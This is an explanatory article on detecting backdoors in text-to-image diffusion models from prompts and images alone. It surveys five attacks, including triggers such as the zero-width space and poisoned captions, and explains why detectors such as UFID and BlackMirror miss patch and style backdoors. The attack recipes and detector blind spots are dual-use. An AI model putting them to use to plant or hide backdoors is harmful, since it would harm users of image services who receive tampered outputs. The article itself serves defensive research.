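# Detecting backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models without access to their weights

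## How a poisoned image generator behaves and what an outsider can see

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has added to the model and that appears only when the prompt contains a particular sign, called the trigger. The model otherwise draws what users ask for, but the trigger changes the picture in a way the attacker chose. For example, the model might draw a cat when the user asked for a dog, or paste a small image into a corner.

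Few users train text-to-image diffusion models themselves, because training takes enormous datasets and a great deal of computing. Most download a finished model from a public site, pay a third party to train one, or send prompts to a model on somebody else's servers. Each option gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor. Someone who downloads a model can inspect its files, but a customer of an online service has to detect any backdoor from the prompts and the resulting images alone.

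### From prompt and noise to picture

Stable Diffusion, the openly released model on which most of the research in this area runs, is a diffusion model, which means that it produces pictures by removing noise. In training, the program takes a real picture $x_0$ and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks, so the blend is nearly all picture at small $t$ and nearly all noise at large $t$. A neural network receives the blend and the picture's caption, and is trained to predict $\epsilon$ by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. The prediction depends on the caption, so the network may treat a brown smudge as part of the picture if the caption mentions a dog, but as noise if it mentions a teapot.

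Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, divide Stable Diffusion into three modules. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of numbers called an embedding. An image autoencoder compresses pictures into a smaller "latent" form and expands them again. The denoising network, a U-Net, works on the latent form and takes in the text through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the emerging picture draw on the words most relevant to it.

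To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks the U-Net what the noise in it looks like, removes some of that, and repeats. At every step the U-Net makes one prediction with the prompt's embedding $c$ and one with a blank prompt $\emptyset$, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\emptyset)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\emptyset)\big)$$

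Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent picture and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the blank prediction cancels out, and a larger $s$ pushes the picture harder towards the prompt.

The starting noise is random and does not depend on the prompt. "A dog on a bed" leaves the breed, the pose, the light and the colour of the blanket open, and the noise determines them. Some samplers also add fresh noise along the way, and *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the variety in the results to the randomness of the step-by-step process. A tester therefore has no single correct picture to compare a suspicious one with, because even a clean model may produce quite different pictures from the same prompt.

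### What the attacker plants

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) defines data poisoning as manipulating a model's training data before or during training, typically by adding a small set of altered examples to a large clean one. It treats a backdoor as a special case, in which the altered examples teach the model a hidden behaviour that a trigger later activates. The target is whatever the attacker wants to appear in the picture when the trigger is used. Some attackers get the same result without changing any training data, so "backdoor" is in practice the wider term.

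BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, usually uses the zero-width space (Unicode character U+200B) as its trigger. The character is invisible on a screen, but the text encoder still reads it. To make the model draw a cat when a prompt containing the trigger asks for a dog, the attacker trains it on unaltered photographs of cats with false captions. For example, the attacker might take the caption "A cat sits in an umbrella", change "cat" to "dog", and put the zero-width space in front. To make the model add a patch to its images instead, the attacker pastes a small picture into the upper left corner of each poisoned training image and adds the trigger to an otherwise truthful caption.

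The model could learn the cat photographs too literally, because there are so few of them. Zhai and colleagues therefore keep a frozen, clean copy of the U-Net as a teacher. The teacher sees the noisy cat photograph with the true caption and makes its noise prediction. The network under attack sees the same photograph with the false caption and has to match that prediction:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{trigger+dog}})-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{\text{cat}})\big\rVert^2$$

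The symbol $\hat\epsilon$ stands for the teacher. What the network learns is to treat "dog" as "cat" whenever the trigger stands in front.

A second term keeps clean prompts working by training the network to predict exactly what the teacher predicts for photographs of dogs with accurate captions. Both terms carry equal weight, so preserving the response to ordinary dog prompts counts as much in training as producing cats for triggered prompts.

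The attack is small in scale. Zhai and colleagues used 500 pairs from a public dataset, 250 for each animal, and only the cat pairs needed false captions. They trained for 8,000 steps with a batch size of 16, or about 256 passes over each pair if 16 was the total batch size. The patch version converged after 2,000 steps, in under two hours on four graphics processors.

After poisoning, the dog-to-cat model produced a cat for 65.8% of triggered prompts. Patch backdoors worked 88.5% to 98.8% of the time, and style backdoors 60.1% to 75.7%. The dog-to-cat model also produced a kitten when a triggered prompt mentioned a puppy, although "puppy" never appeared in the poisoned captions. Poisoning did not worsen results on clean prompts under the usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a batch of generated pictures is from real ones. The clean model scored 12.97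 and the poisoned one 12.75, where lower is better, so a buyer who checked only general picture quality would have accepted the poisoned model. Fine-tuning it on the buyer's own ordinary data would not reliably have removed the backdoor, since a patch backdoor survived 10,000 further steps in a test.

The 65.8% success rate also means that about one triggered request in three failed to produce the target. A tester who looks only at the pictures can't tell that those requests contained the trigger.

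### Five attacks and their triggers

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, tested their detector on BadT2I and four other attacks. These five attacks recur in tests of detectors, and they introduce backdoors into the model in quite different ways.

Rickrolling fine-tunes the text encoder, using only text, and leaves the U-Net unchanged. Struppek and colleagues train a copy of the encoder to give a prompt containing the trigger the embedding that the clean encoder would give another prompt chosen by the attacker. The trigger can be a letter from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one. The attacker's prompt replaces the user's text entirely in the target-prompt variant, while the target-attribute variant only adds something to it, such as a style. Planting one backdoor takes less than two minutes.

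EvilEdit needs neither data nor training. Wang and colleagues rewrite the matrices through which the cross-attention layers read the text. They look for a new matrix $W^*$ that minimises

$$\lVert W^*c_{\text{trigger}}-Wc_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert^2,$$

where $W$ is the original matrix. The first part makes the trigger read like the target and the second keeps the change small. A formula gives the solution directly, within a second, and the edit touches 2.2% of the model's parameters. When the trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat", a whitelist protects the words "beautiful" and "cat" on their own.

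Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, plant a backdoor through personalisation. This popular feature lets users teach a model about, for instance, their own dog from a few photographs labelled "[V] dog", where "[V]" is an arbitrary tag. The attacker instead gives that label to photographs of, for example, a particular pink backpack, and the model learns to associate "[V] dog" with that backpack. One version of the attack, based on Textual Inversion, learns a new entry for the text encoder's dictionary and leaves the U-Net unchanged. Another, based on DreamBooth, retrains the U-Net and is less reliable, because "[V] dog" sometimes still produces a dog. Researchers working on detection call the attack PaaS and mostly use the Textual Inversion version.

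*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) ties a trigger word to a single target picture. It adds the word to captions, pairs all of those captions with the picture, and trains a small set of extra weights while the text encoder stays frozen. The nonsense word "mignneko" worked well on both datasets tested. "Anonymous" worked on captions of celebrity faces but poorly on captions of Pokémon, where adding it barely changed the caption's embedding. When the embeddings with and without the trigger are that close, the model cannot distinguish them, and the target picture starts to appear for clean prompts as well.

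| Attack | How the attacker implants it | Example trigger | Visible effect | Data poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Fine-tunes the U-Net on altered text-image pairs, beside a frozen clean copy | Zero-width space before the prompt | Cat for dog, a pasted patch, or a black-and-white style | Yes, with a special training loss |
| Rickrolling | Fine-tunes the text encoder on text alone | Look-alike letter, such as a Cyrillic "o" | Content from a hidden prompt, or an added style | No pairs involved; alters the text encoder |
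| EvilEdit | Rewrites cross-attention matrices by formula | "beautiful cat" | Zebra for cat | No; alters the weights directly |
| PaaS | Personalises the model with a few mismatched pictures | "[V] dog" | A particular other object for the dog | Yes |
| VillanDiffusion | Trains extra weights on triggered captions that all share one picture | "mignneko" or "latte" | The same picture whatever the prompt | Yes |

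The last column depends on how poisoning is defined. Wang and colleagues also count Rickrolling as data poisoning because it fine-tunes on altered examples, but those examples contain no images, and the fine-tuning changes the text encoder. If poisoning means altering text-image pairs, BadT2I, PaaS and VillanDiffusion qualify. All five papers, including these three, give the attacker control of the model or its training, so none shows that someone could plant such a backdoor just by posting doctored images online for a company to collect.

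Triggers also differ in how likely users are to type them. Hardly anyone enters a zero-width space on purpose, but Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a tool that "improves" prompts and have it insert the character. People do write "beautiful cat" on their own. Position can matter too. EvilEdit's phrase works anywhere in the prompt, but Zhai and colleagues trained one BadT2I model to respond to "I love diffusion" only when the full phrase came at the start. A trigger does not need to be a fixed string. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt, so there is no specific character or word to search for.

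### Four things that can happen to the picture

Someone who only sends prompts can't tell which part of the model an attacker changed. Rickrolling alters the text encoder and EvilEdit alters the U-Net, yet both can produce a cat in place of a dog. It therefore makes sense to classify backdoors from outside by their effects. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, lists object replacement, style modification and inserted patches among the possible targets. Li and colleagues work with those three and with a fixed image.

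Take the request "A dog sleeps on a bed near the window", with a zero-width space in front that the user cannot see.

- If the backdoor replaces an object, the user gets a cat asleep on a bed near a window. The bed and the window are as requested. Ask again and a different cat lies on a different bed.
- If it inserts a patch, the dog is there, in its proper surroundings, but the upper left corner holds a small unrelated picture. Zhai and colleagues used a landscape, a letter "M" and a line-drawn smiling face.
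- If it changes the style, dog, bed and window all appear, in black and white or as an oil painting that nobody asked for.
- If it fixes the whole image, dog, bed and window all vanish, and the same picture comes back every time. VillanDiffusion does this, with a trigger word in place of the invisible character.

The fixed image is the most conspicuous effect because the picture plainly has nothing to do with the request. With the other effects, the picture still follows most of the prompt, and the rest of it varies as freely as it does in a clean model. A user could easily mistake a black-and-white dog for a chance variation in style. Rickrolling's target-prompt variant falls between the categories. The hidden prompt replaces everything the user wrote, but the pictures still differ because the noise does. Li and colleagues classify this variant as object replacement and test it by turning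 "dog" into "cat".

### What the tester has to work with

A tester with white-box access can read the model's weights and observe its internal signals while it generates an image. Li and colleagues cite white-box detectors that examine attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture, and others that look for abnormal activity in individual neurons. With black-box access, the tester can only submit prompts and see the returned images, without knowing the model's architecture, weights or training data. Li and colleagues assume that a black-box tester knows which kinds of attack exist, but not whether any of them is present. Some existing detectors work under these conditions by comparing images with one another or with the prompt.

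Black-box testers can still read the prompt and should check it for hidden characters. A zero-width space is invisible on screen but appears in the list of character codes, and a service could remove it before the prompt reaches the model. This would block that trigger but not one made of ordinary words, such as "beautiful cat", which testers have to detect from the generated images.

A tester may want to screen individual requests or audit the whole model. Request screening checks whether a backdoor affected the image returned for a particular prompt. A service that suspects its own model might run this check on every request. A model audit checks whether the model contains a backdoor at all, which is much harder because the auditor starts without a triggered prompt. If the trigger is the zero-width space, a screener has a triggered prompt to examine as soon as a user submits one containing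 that character. An auditor who types "a dog sleeps on a bed" into the same model gets a dog, and will keep getting dogs as long as the prompts don't contain the trigger, because the attacker trained the model to respond normally to clean prompts. Most published black-box detectors, including the one by Li and colleagues, do request screening.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A screening detector either flags a request or lets it pass, and it can be wrong both ways. Li and colleagues generated 200 prompts for each combination of attack and target and put the trigger into half of them. For BadT2I's patch they publish percentages only, but the following counts reproduce every one of those percentages:

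| | Backdoor active | Clean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 96 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 84 |

Recall is the share of backdoored cases that the detector flags: 96 out of 100, or 96%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 96 out of 112, or 85.7%. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake: 16 out of 100, or 16%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number,

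$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which gives 90.6% here and drops sharply if either ingredient is poor.

F1 can, however, make a poor detector look better than it is. A detector that flagged all 200 requests without examining them would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%, so an F1 in the sixties may mean very little on a test with this mixture. The detector's false positive rate of 100% would make the problem clear.

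Triggers sometimes fail, which affects how test cases are labelled. The supplement to *BlackMirror* explains that a separate check, which unlike the detector is given the attacker's target, looks for that target in each image. If the target is absent, the case counts as clean even if the prompt contained the trigger. Recall in these tests therefore measures how often the detector catches a backdoor that worked. Precision also depends on how common such cases are. Half the prompts in this test carried a trigger, but triggers are presumably far rarer on a real service, so a much larger share of the detector's alarms would be false there, even with the same recall and false positive rate.

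## Comparing several images from one request with each other

Repeating a request exposes a fixed-image backdoor because the same picture comes back each time. Guan, Hu and colleagues built the detector *UFID* (2024) on this observation and describe it as the first unified black-box method for diffusion models. UFID screens requests, and its basic form compares the returned images only with each other, not with the prompt. They presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025, and researchers still compare newer detectors with it. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), for example, uses it as one of four baselines.

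### From one prompt to one score

Suppose a user submits "A dog sleeps on a bed near the window". The detector makes several copies of the prompt, four by default, and appends a different phrase to each, chosen at random from a pool of unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer". The model then generates one image for the original prompt and one for each variant. Appending keeps every character of the request, including any invisible ones, whereas deleting words could remove the trigger.

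Next, an image encoder turns each picture into an embedding. Guan and colleagues mainly use CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose training brings a picture and its caption close together. Pictures with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings $u$ and $v$ align:

$$S_c(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

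It equals 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The detector calculates it for every pair of pictures and combines the results into one score. Guan and colleagues call this score the graph density, because they treat the pictures as the nodes of a graph and the similarities as weights on the lines between them. They print the formula as

$$DS=\frac{\sum_{m<n}S_c\big(f(y^m),f(y^n)\big)}{|M|\,(|M|-1)},$$

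where $y^m$ is the $m$-th picture, $f$ is the encoder and $|M|$ is the number of pictures. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the service rejects the request. Otherwise the user receives the picture that the model drew for the original prompt.

The divisor in this formula is twice as large as it should be for an average. Four pictures form six pairs, and the sum includes each pair once, but the divisor is $4\times3=12$. Four identical pictures would therefore score 0.5 instead of 1. The paper also gives two sizes for the batch: $|M|$ pictures in the definition, and $|M|+1$ in the algorithm, which also counts the original prompt's picture. A tester can avoid both problems by taking the plain average over all pairs.

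Here is an invented example with four pictures, $a$ to $d$. One request is clean and the other triggers a fixed-image backdoor.

| Pair | Clean request | Triggered request |
|---|---:|---:|
| $a,b$ | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| $a,c$ | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| $a,d$ | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| $b,c$ | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| $b,d$ | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| $c,d$ | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Sum | 4.86 | 5.67 |
| Plain average (sum ÷ 6) | 0.810 | 0.945 |
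| Score as printed (sum ÷ 12) | 0.405 | 0.473 |

With a threshold of 0.88 on the plain average, the detector would pass the clean request and reject the triggered one. The equivalent threshold on the printed scale is 0.44. The constant doesn't change the result as long as it is applied to both the score and the threshold.

In the paper, the score and the threshold $\tau$ are on different scales. To set $\tau$, Guan and colleagues generate one image for each of a small number of clean prompts, 20 by default. They calculate each image's average similarity to all the others and use the highest average as the threshold. These averages can reach 1, but the score as printed can't exceed 0.5 for a batch of four images.

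The rule is also odd because the 20 pictures come from 20 different prompts, while the detector applies the threshold to pictures that share most of one prompt. Even with a clean model, four pictures of a dog on a bed will usually resemble each other more than pictures of a dog, a bridge and a bowl of soup do. The problem is probably smaller for a model that draws only faces, since its pictures are similar even when the prompts differ. For a general-purpose service, it seems safer to build the clean comparison batches exactly as the detector builds the batches it screens.

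### Why a trigger should make the pictures alike

Guan and colleagues justify the method with a causal argument. In clean generation, the input determines the picture, so changing the input changes the picture. An attacker adds another connection by putting a trigger in the input and training the model to produce the target in response. The attack is thus a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together. The trigger then largely determines the picture, and the rest of the input has little influence.

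The analysis behind this method covers unconditional diffusion models, which take no prompt and generate an image from the starting noise alone. The trigger is a pattern, such as a Hello Kitty image, that the attacker blends into that noise. The detector adds more noise with a small weight, for instance 0.01. A triggered input then has the same pattern on slightly different noise, so the model generates the attacker's target image again. Words can't be adjusted by such small amounts, so the text-to-image version appends whole phrases to the prompt.

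A phrase such as "Iron Man" is a much bigger change, however, and may well put a man in red armour next to the bed. The pictures stay alike only if the trigger also overrides the phrase, and there is no reason to expect that from a backdoor that only swaps the dog for a cat.

The trigger also has to keep working after the phrase lengthens the prompt. *PEPPER* (2025), a defence that rewrites prompts to disable triggers, reports that backdoors become less effective when prompts are long and detailed. A trigger based on meaning may be even more fragile, since an unrelated phrase can change the meaning of the whole prompt. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* lists UFID among the defences that work much less well against such backdoors.

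Guan and colleagues also offer a theorem. It treats the outputs of the model as normally distributed, with variance $\sigma_c$ for clean pictures and $\sigma_b$ for backdoored ones, and it assumes that

$$\sigma_c\ge\sigma_b+\rho^2.$$

Here $\rho^2$ is the factor by which the added noise multiplies the variance of the input, and the proof sets it to 2. A lemma states that the variance of the output then shrinks by the same factor, for clean and backdoored pictures alike. It follows that

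$$\sigma_c'-\sigma_b'=\frac{\sigma_c-\sigma_b}{\rho^2}\ge1.$$

From this they derive that two clean pictures lie further apart on average than two backdoored ones.

If the variances start at 10 and 4, they become 5 and 2, and the gap falls from 6 to 3. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that backdoored pictures vary less than clean ones, and it proves only that some difference remains after the perturbation. The lemma is also hard to reconcile with the causal argument, in which a perturbation makes clean pictures vary more. The result therefore depends on whether the assumption holds for a given backdoor, which can only be determined by measurement.

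### UFID's own results

For text-to-image models, Guan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4, fine-tuned either on captioned celebrity faces (the CelebA-D dataset) or on captioned pictures of Pokémon. They used captions held out of training as clean requests and added triggers to them to make the backdoored requests.

Their main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored request scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike precision and recall, the AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

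| Attack | Target | Precision, faces | Recall, faces | AUC, faces | AUC, Pokémon |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VillanDiffusion | One picture of a cat | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | "A drawing of a bird with blue eyes" | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Black-and-white photo | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| PaaS | A cat toy | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

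VillanDiffusion is the easiest to detect because it returns the same picture whatever the prompt. PaaS is the hardest, since the cat toy can appear in any pose and setting. If the test contained as many clean requests as backdoored ones, the precision and recall for PaaS on faces imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 23% of clean requests, compared with about 8% for VillanDiffusion.

UFID's performance on text-to-image models depends strongly on the encoder, although the paper's summary says the method works well with different encoders. On the Pokémon model with VillanDiffusion, the AUC was 0.94 with the default CLIP encoder but only 0.64 to 0.68 with two encoders trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For Rickrolling's target-prompt attack, the corresponding figures were 0.91 and 0.66 to 0.68. A larger CLIP encoder did slightly worse than the default in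 both cases. The ImageNet encoders had done very well on the unconditional models, which generated tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, so results on those models were a poor guide to results on text-to-image models.

Batches built from four variants balanced accuracy and time well, and results were stable with larger batches. Generating the extra images takes most of the time. *BlackMirror* measured an average of about 24 seconds per request for UFID.

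Guan and colleagues also tested UFID against an attacker who knows how it works and makes the target more varied. This attacker trains the model to respond to the trigger sometimes with the target, a picture of Mickey Mouse, and sometimes with ordinary clean pictures. UFID's performance gradually declined as the share of clean pictures rose, but the backdoor also failed. The mean squared error between the triggered pictures and the Mickey Mouse picture jumped above 0.15, and at that level they no longer resembled him.

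This result is reassuring only when the attacker wants one particular picture. That was the goal in the test, which used an unconditional model on CIFAR-10, so any added variety worked against it. Variety doesn't hurt an attacker who will accept any cat, and BadT2I produces a different cat each time and still succeeds.

### Why partial changes escape

The supplement to *BlackMirror* reports the average similarity of the images in UFID's batches, separately for clean and backdoored requests. All the values are well above 0.5, so they are evidently plain averages.

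| Backdoor | Clean | Backdoored | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 0.8167 | 0.9446 | 0.1279 |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | 0.7989 | 0.9308 | 0.1319 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.7484 | 0.7667 | 0.0183 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.7484 | 0.7643 | 0.0159 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.7484 | 0.7569 | 0.0085 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white attribute | 0.7989 | 0.8063 | 0.0074 |

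A threshold of 0.88 would easily separate the averages in the first two rows but miss the backdoored average in the other four. Lowering it would not help much, because the clean averages range from 0.748 to 0.817 across these tests. That spread is several times the difference between the clean and backdoored averages in any of the four rows. A threshold of 0.76 would flag the average backdoored request in the BadT2I patch test, but also the average clean request in both Rickrolling tests and the VillanDiffusion test.

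The dog-to-cat case shows most clearly why the signal disappears. A clean model asked for a sleeping dog draws a dog in every picture, which already makes the pictures somewhat alike. The poisoned model draws a cat in every picture instead, and the rest varies as before, so there is little reason for the pictures to become more alike.

A backdoor that adds a patch or changes the style gives every image a common feature: the same small landscape in the corner, or a lack of colour. But this raises the similarity between the images' CLIP embeddings by less than 0.02. Each embedding summarises a whole image, and the patch covers only a small part of it, while a change of style leaves the objects and their arrangement free to vary.

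UFID can also detect backdoors that override the entire prompt but still produce varied pictures, such as Rickrolling's target-prompt variant. The hidden prompt in this attack replaces the user's whole text and, if the attack works as designed, the phrases UFID appends to it. The model then in effect draws one prompt several times, which was enough to produce a similarity of 0.93. *BlackMirror* therefore slightly overstates UFID's limits when it calls the method effective only against fixed images.

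Generating more images per request doesn't solve the problem. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) tested UFID with 15 variations per request and found the same split. UFID scored 88.50 against Rickrolling's target-prompt variant and 87.22 against a backdoor with a preset image, but only 17.01 against Rickrolling's target-attribute variant and 16.52 against a backdoor that imposed a style. More images only make the estimate of average similarity more precise, and for the last two attacks that average hardly differs between triggered and clean requests.

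These results are hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.87 that Guan and colleagues report for the target-attribute variant. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because a detector can rank requests fairly well and still miss most backdoors at a strict threshold. The models also differed. Guan and colleagues tested one that draws faces and one that draws Pokémon, whereas Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with prompts written like ordinary photo captions. Neither test isolates the cause of the difference, but Li and colleagues' test is closer to what a public image service would receive.

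### An added comparison with the prompt

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID's performance is limited when the target images are as diverse as clean ones, as with BadT2I. In their appendix, they examine a version of BadT2I that draws a bicycle when a triggered prompt asks for a motorbike. The graph densities of clean and backdoored requests overlapped so much that UFID could hardly tell them apart.

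Their remedy is a further term, which they call Corre. It compares the picture $y$ with the prompt $x$ through CLIP's image and text encoders:

$$\text{Corre}(x,y)=-\langle \text{CLIP}(y),\text{CLIP}(x)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the image matches the prompt. The term has a minus sign, so an image of a bicycle generated for the prompt "motorbike" should raise the score. The detector multiplies the graph density by $|M|-1$ to bring it to a similar scale as this term, then adds the two. For a batch of four images, the scaled density is 1.5 times the plain average similarity.

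Guan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 prompts for each of BadT2I's three types of backdoor, then added the trigger to them to make the backdoored requests. The combined score reached an AUC of 0.90 for patches, 0.94 for replaced objects and 0.86 for styles. They give no AUC for either term alone in this test, so each term's contribution is uncertain. The comparison with the prompt presumably contributed more, since the density barely separated the motorbike requests.

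## Comparing the image with the words of the prompt

Comparing an image with its prompt can reveal a problem without a second image, as when a user asks for a dog and gets a cat. It can also expose backdoors that UFID tends to miss because they leave the images as varied as before. Guan and colleagues added one such comparison, a CLIP score, to UFID. Li and colleagues tested a CLIP score on its own, found it too coarse, and built the first stage of *BlackMirror* to compare the image with the prompt object by object.

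### One score for the whole image

The simple version takes the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and of the image, and raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold. This requires only the image that the user has already received. The supplement to *BlackMirror* gives the average scores:

| Backdoor | Clean | Backdoored | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PaaS, dog to cat | 0.3158 | 0.2129 | 0.1029 |
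| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 0.2920 | 0.1979 | 0.0941 |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | 0.3183 | 0.2506 | 0.0677 |
| EvilEdit, object replacement | 0.3167 | 0.2768 | 0.0399 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white attribute | 0.3199 | 0.2917 | 0.0282 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.3206 | 0.3046 | 0.0160 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.3206 | 0.3190 | 0.0016 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.3206 | 0.3203 | 0.0003 |

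Even clean images have a CLIP score of only about 0.3, so the differences between scores matter more than their absolute values. VillanDiffusion's fixed picture is unrelated to the prompt and lowers the score by about a third. BadT2I's patch hardly changes the score, because a small landscape in the corner doesn't conflict with the prompt, and CLIP represents the whole image as a single embedding, in which everything that still matches the prompt outweighs the patch.

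The same swap of a dog for a cat lowers the similarity between image and prompt by 0.10 under PaaS but by only 0.016 under BadT2I. The triggers may explain part of the difference. PaaS leaves the tag "[V]" in the prompt, which matches nothing in the picture, while BadT2I adds only an invisible character.

No single threshold suits all these cases. A threshold of 0.30 would flag the average clean request in the VillanDiffusion test and pass the average cat image in the BadT2I test. The clean score in the VillanDiffusion test may be low because its prompts are more literary than the others. One describes a studio that "smelled of paint and sawdust", which is hard to match to a picture.

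In *BlackMirror*'s main test, the CLIP baseline caught 96% of the working backdoors for Rickrolling's target-prompt variant, but it also flagged 36% of clean requests. For BadT2I's black-and-white style, it flagged 32% of backdoored requests and 36% of clean ones, slightly worse than guessing. Guan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for patches, which is surprising given these results. An average drop of 0.0003 could hardly contribute to that AUC, so the two tests must differ in some important respect.

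Li and colleagues tried scoring separate regions of the image as a remedy. This raised F1 for patches from 50.0% to 66.7%, a score that a detector could match by flagging every request. For styles, F1 stayed at about 51%, presumably because a style affects every region alike. Li and colleagues also tried a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a question and answers in text, as a direct detector. It reached 54.4% for patches and 56.9% for styles, so even a capable VLM evidently needs more specific questions.

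### Listing the objects

The first stage of *BlackMirror*, called MirrorMatch, turns the prompt and the image each into a list of objects. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "a dog sits in an opened umbrella on the road", preceded by a zero-width space. The backdoored model draws a cat in the umbrella.

A language model, Qwen-8B, reads the prompt and produces a record of the objects mentioned, the style if there is one, and whether the image should include a patch, logo, watermark or QR code. In the example, the objects are a dog, an umbrella and a road. MirrorMatch keeps all of them because the attacker could replace any of them. The language model runs without random sampling, so the same prompt should always give the same record.

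The VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then lists the objects in the image. This list is less reliable, since a picture contains many background details and the model may mention a different selection each time. MirrorMatch therefore collects $K$ answers with random sampling switched on, and keeps an object only if it appears in at least half of them:

$$O_{\text{res}}=\Big\{o:\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}[o\in O_i]\ \ge\ \lceil K/2\rceil\Big\}$$

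Here $O_i$ is the list in the $i$-th answer, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the object is on that list and 0 otherwise. With the default of five answers, an object needs three mentions. Suppose the VLM gives these answers, which are invented for illustration:

| Answer | Objects listed |
|---|---|
| 1 | cat, umbrella, road, tree |
| 2 | cat, umbrella, road |
| 3 | cat, umbrella, road, tree, car |
| 4 | cat, umbrella, street, tree |
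| 5 | cat, umbrella, road, leaf |

The cat and the umbrella get five votes each, the road four and the tree three, so all of them stay. The car, the street and the leaf get one vote each and drop out.

The effect of the vote is easy to calculate if the answers are independent. An object that the VLM lists with probability $p$ survives with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

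An object that appears in one answer out of five on average passes the vote 5.8% of the time, while one that appears in four out of five passes 94.2% of the time. In tests on object-replacement attacks, voting lowered *BlackMirror*'s false positive rate by about 5% on average. It also saved about four seconds per request, because it left fewer suspicious objects for the later stage to check.

The vote removes random errors but not consistent ones. If this VLM misidentifies something in the image as a tree, it will probably do so all five times. The formula also counts each exact name separately, so two votes for "cat", two for "kitten" and one for "animal" would eliminate the cat, although the missing dog would still reveal the swap.

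### Safe, new and lost objects

The lists may use different words for the same thing, such as "street" and "road", so MirrorMatch first has the language model decide whether an object from one list and an object from the other refer to the same concept. Under the instructions in the *BlackMirror* supplement, synonyms count as a match, and so does a pair in which one object is "a subset or typical visual instance of the other". The model should report a difference only if the two are clearly different types of object.

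With matching names treated as equal, three sets follow:

$$O_{\text{safe}}=O_{\text{ins}}\cap O_{\text{res}},\qquad O_{\text{new}}=O_{\text{res}}\setminus O_{\text{safe}},\qquad O_{\text{lost}}=O_{\text{ins}}\setminus O_{\text{safe}}$$

$O_{\text{ins}}$ is the list from the prompt and $O_{\text{res}}$ the list from the image. Safe objects appear in both. New objects appear only in the image, and lost objects only in the prompt. For the dog in the umbrella,

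- $O_{\text{ins}}$ = {dog, umbrella, road}
- $O_{\text{res}}$ = {cat, umbrella, road, tree}
- $O_{\text{safe}}$ = {umbrella, road}
- $O_{\text{new}}$ = {cat, tree}
- $O_{\text{lost}}$ = {dog}

The cat and the dog are traces of the backdoor. The tree is a benign deviation, since the prompt didn't mention one but trees often stand beside roads. At this stage, MirrorMatch cannot distinguish these two kinds of mismatch, so it treats every new or lost object as suspicious. Only the second stage, which checks whether a mismatch persists when the prompt changes, can identify the tree as benign. When Li and colleagues switched that stage off, the detector flagged 93% of clean requests on average.

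The comparison still has an advantage over a CLIP score, because it identifies what is wrong. A person who reads "lost: dog; new: cat, tree" can check the image for those objects, but with only a similarity of 0.3046 they wouldn't know what to look for.

### Asking about patches and styles

An object list may leave out a small picture in the corner, and it usually doesn't show that the whole image is black and white. *BlackMirror* therefore runs two comparisons besides the one for objects, and passes a mismatch in any of the three to the second stage.

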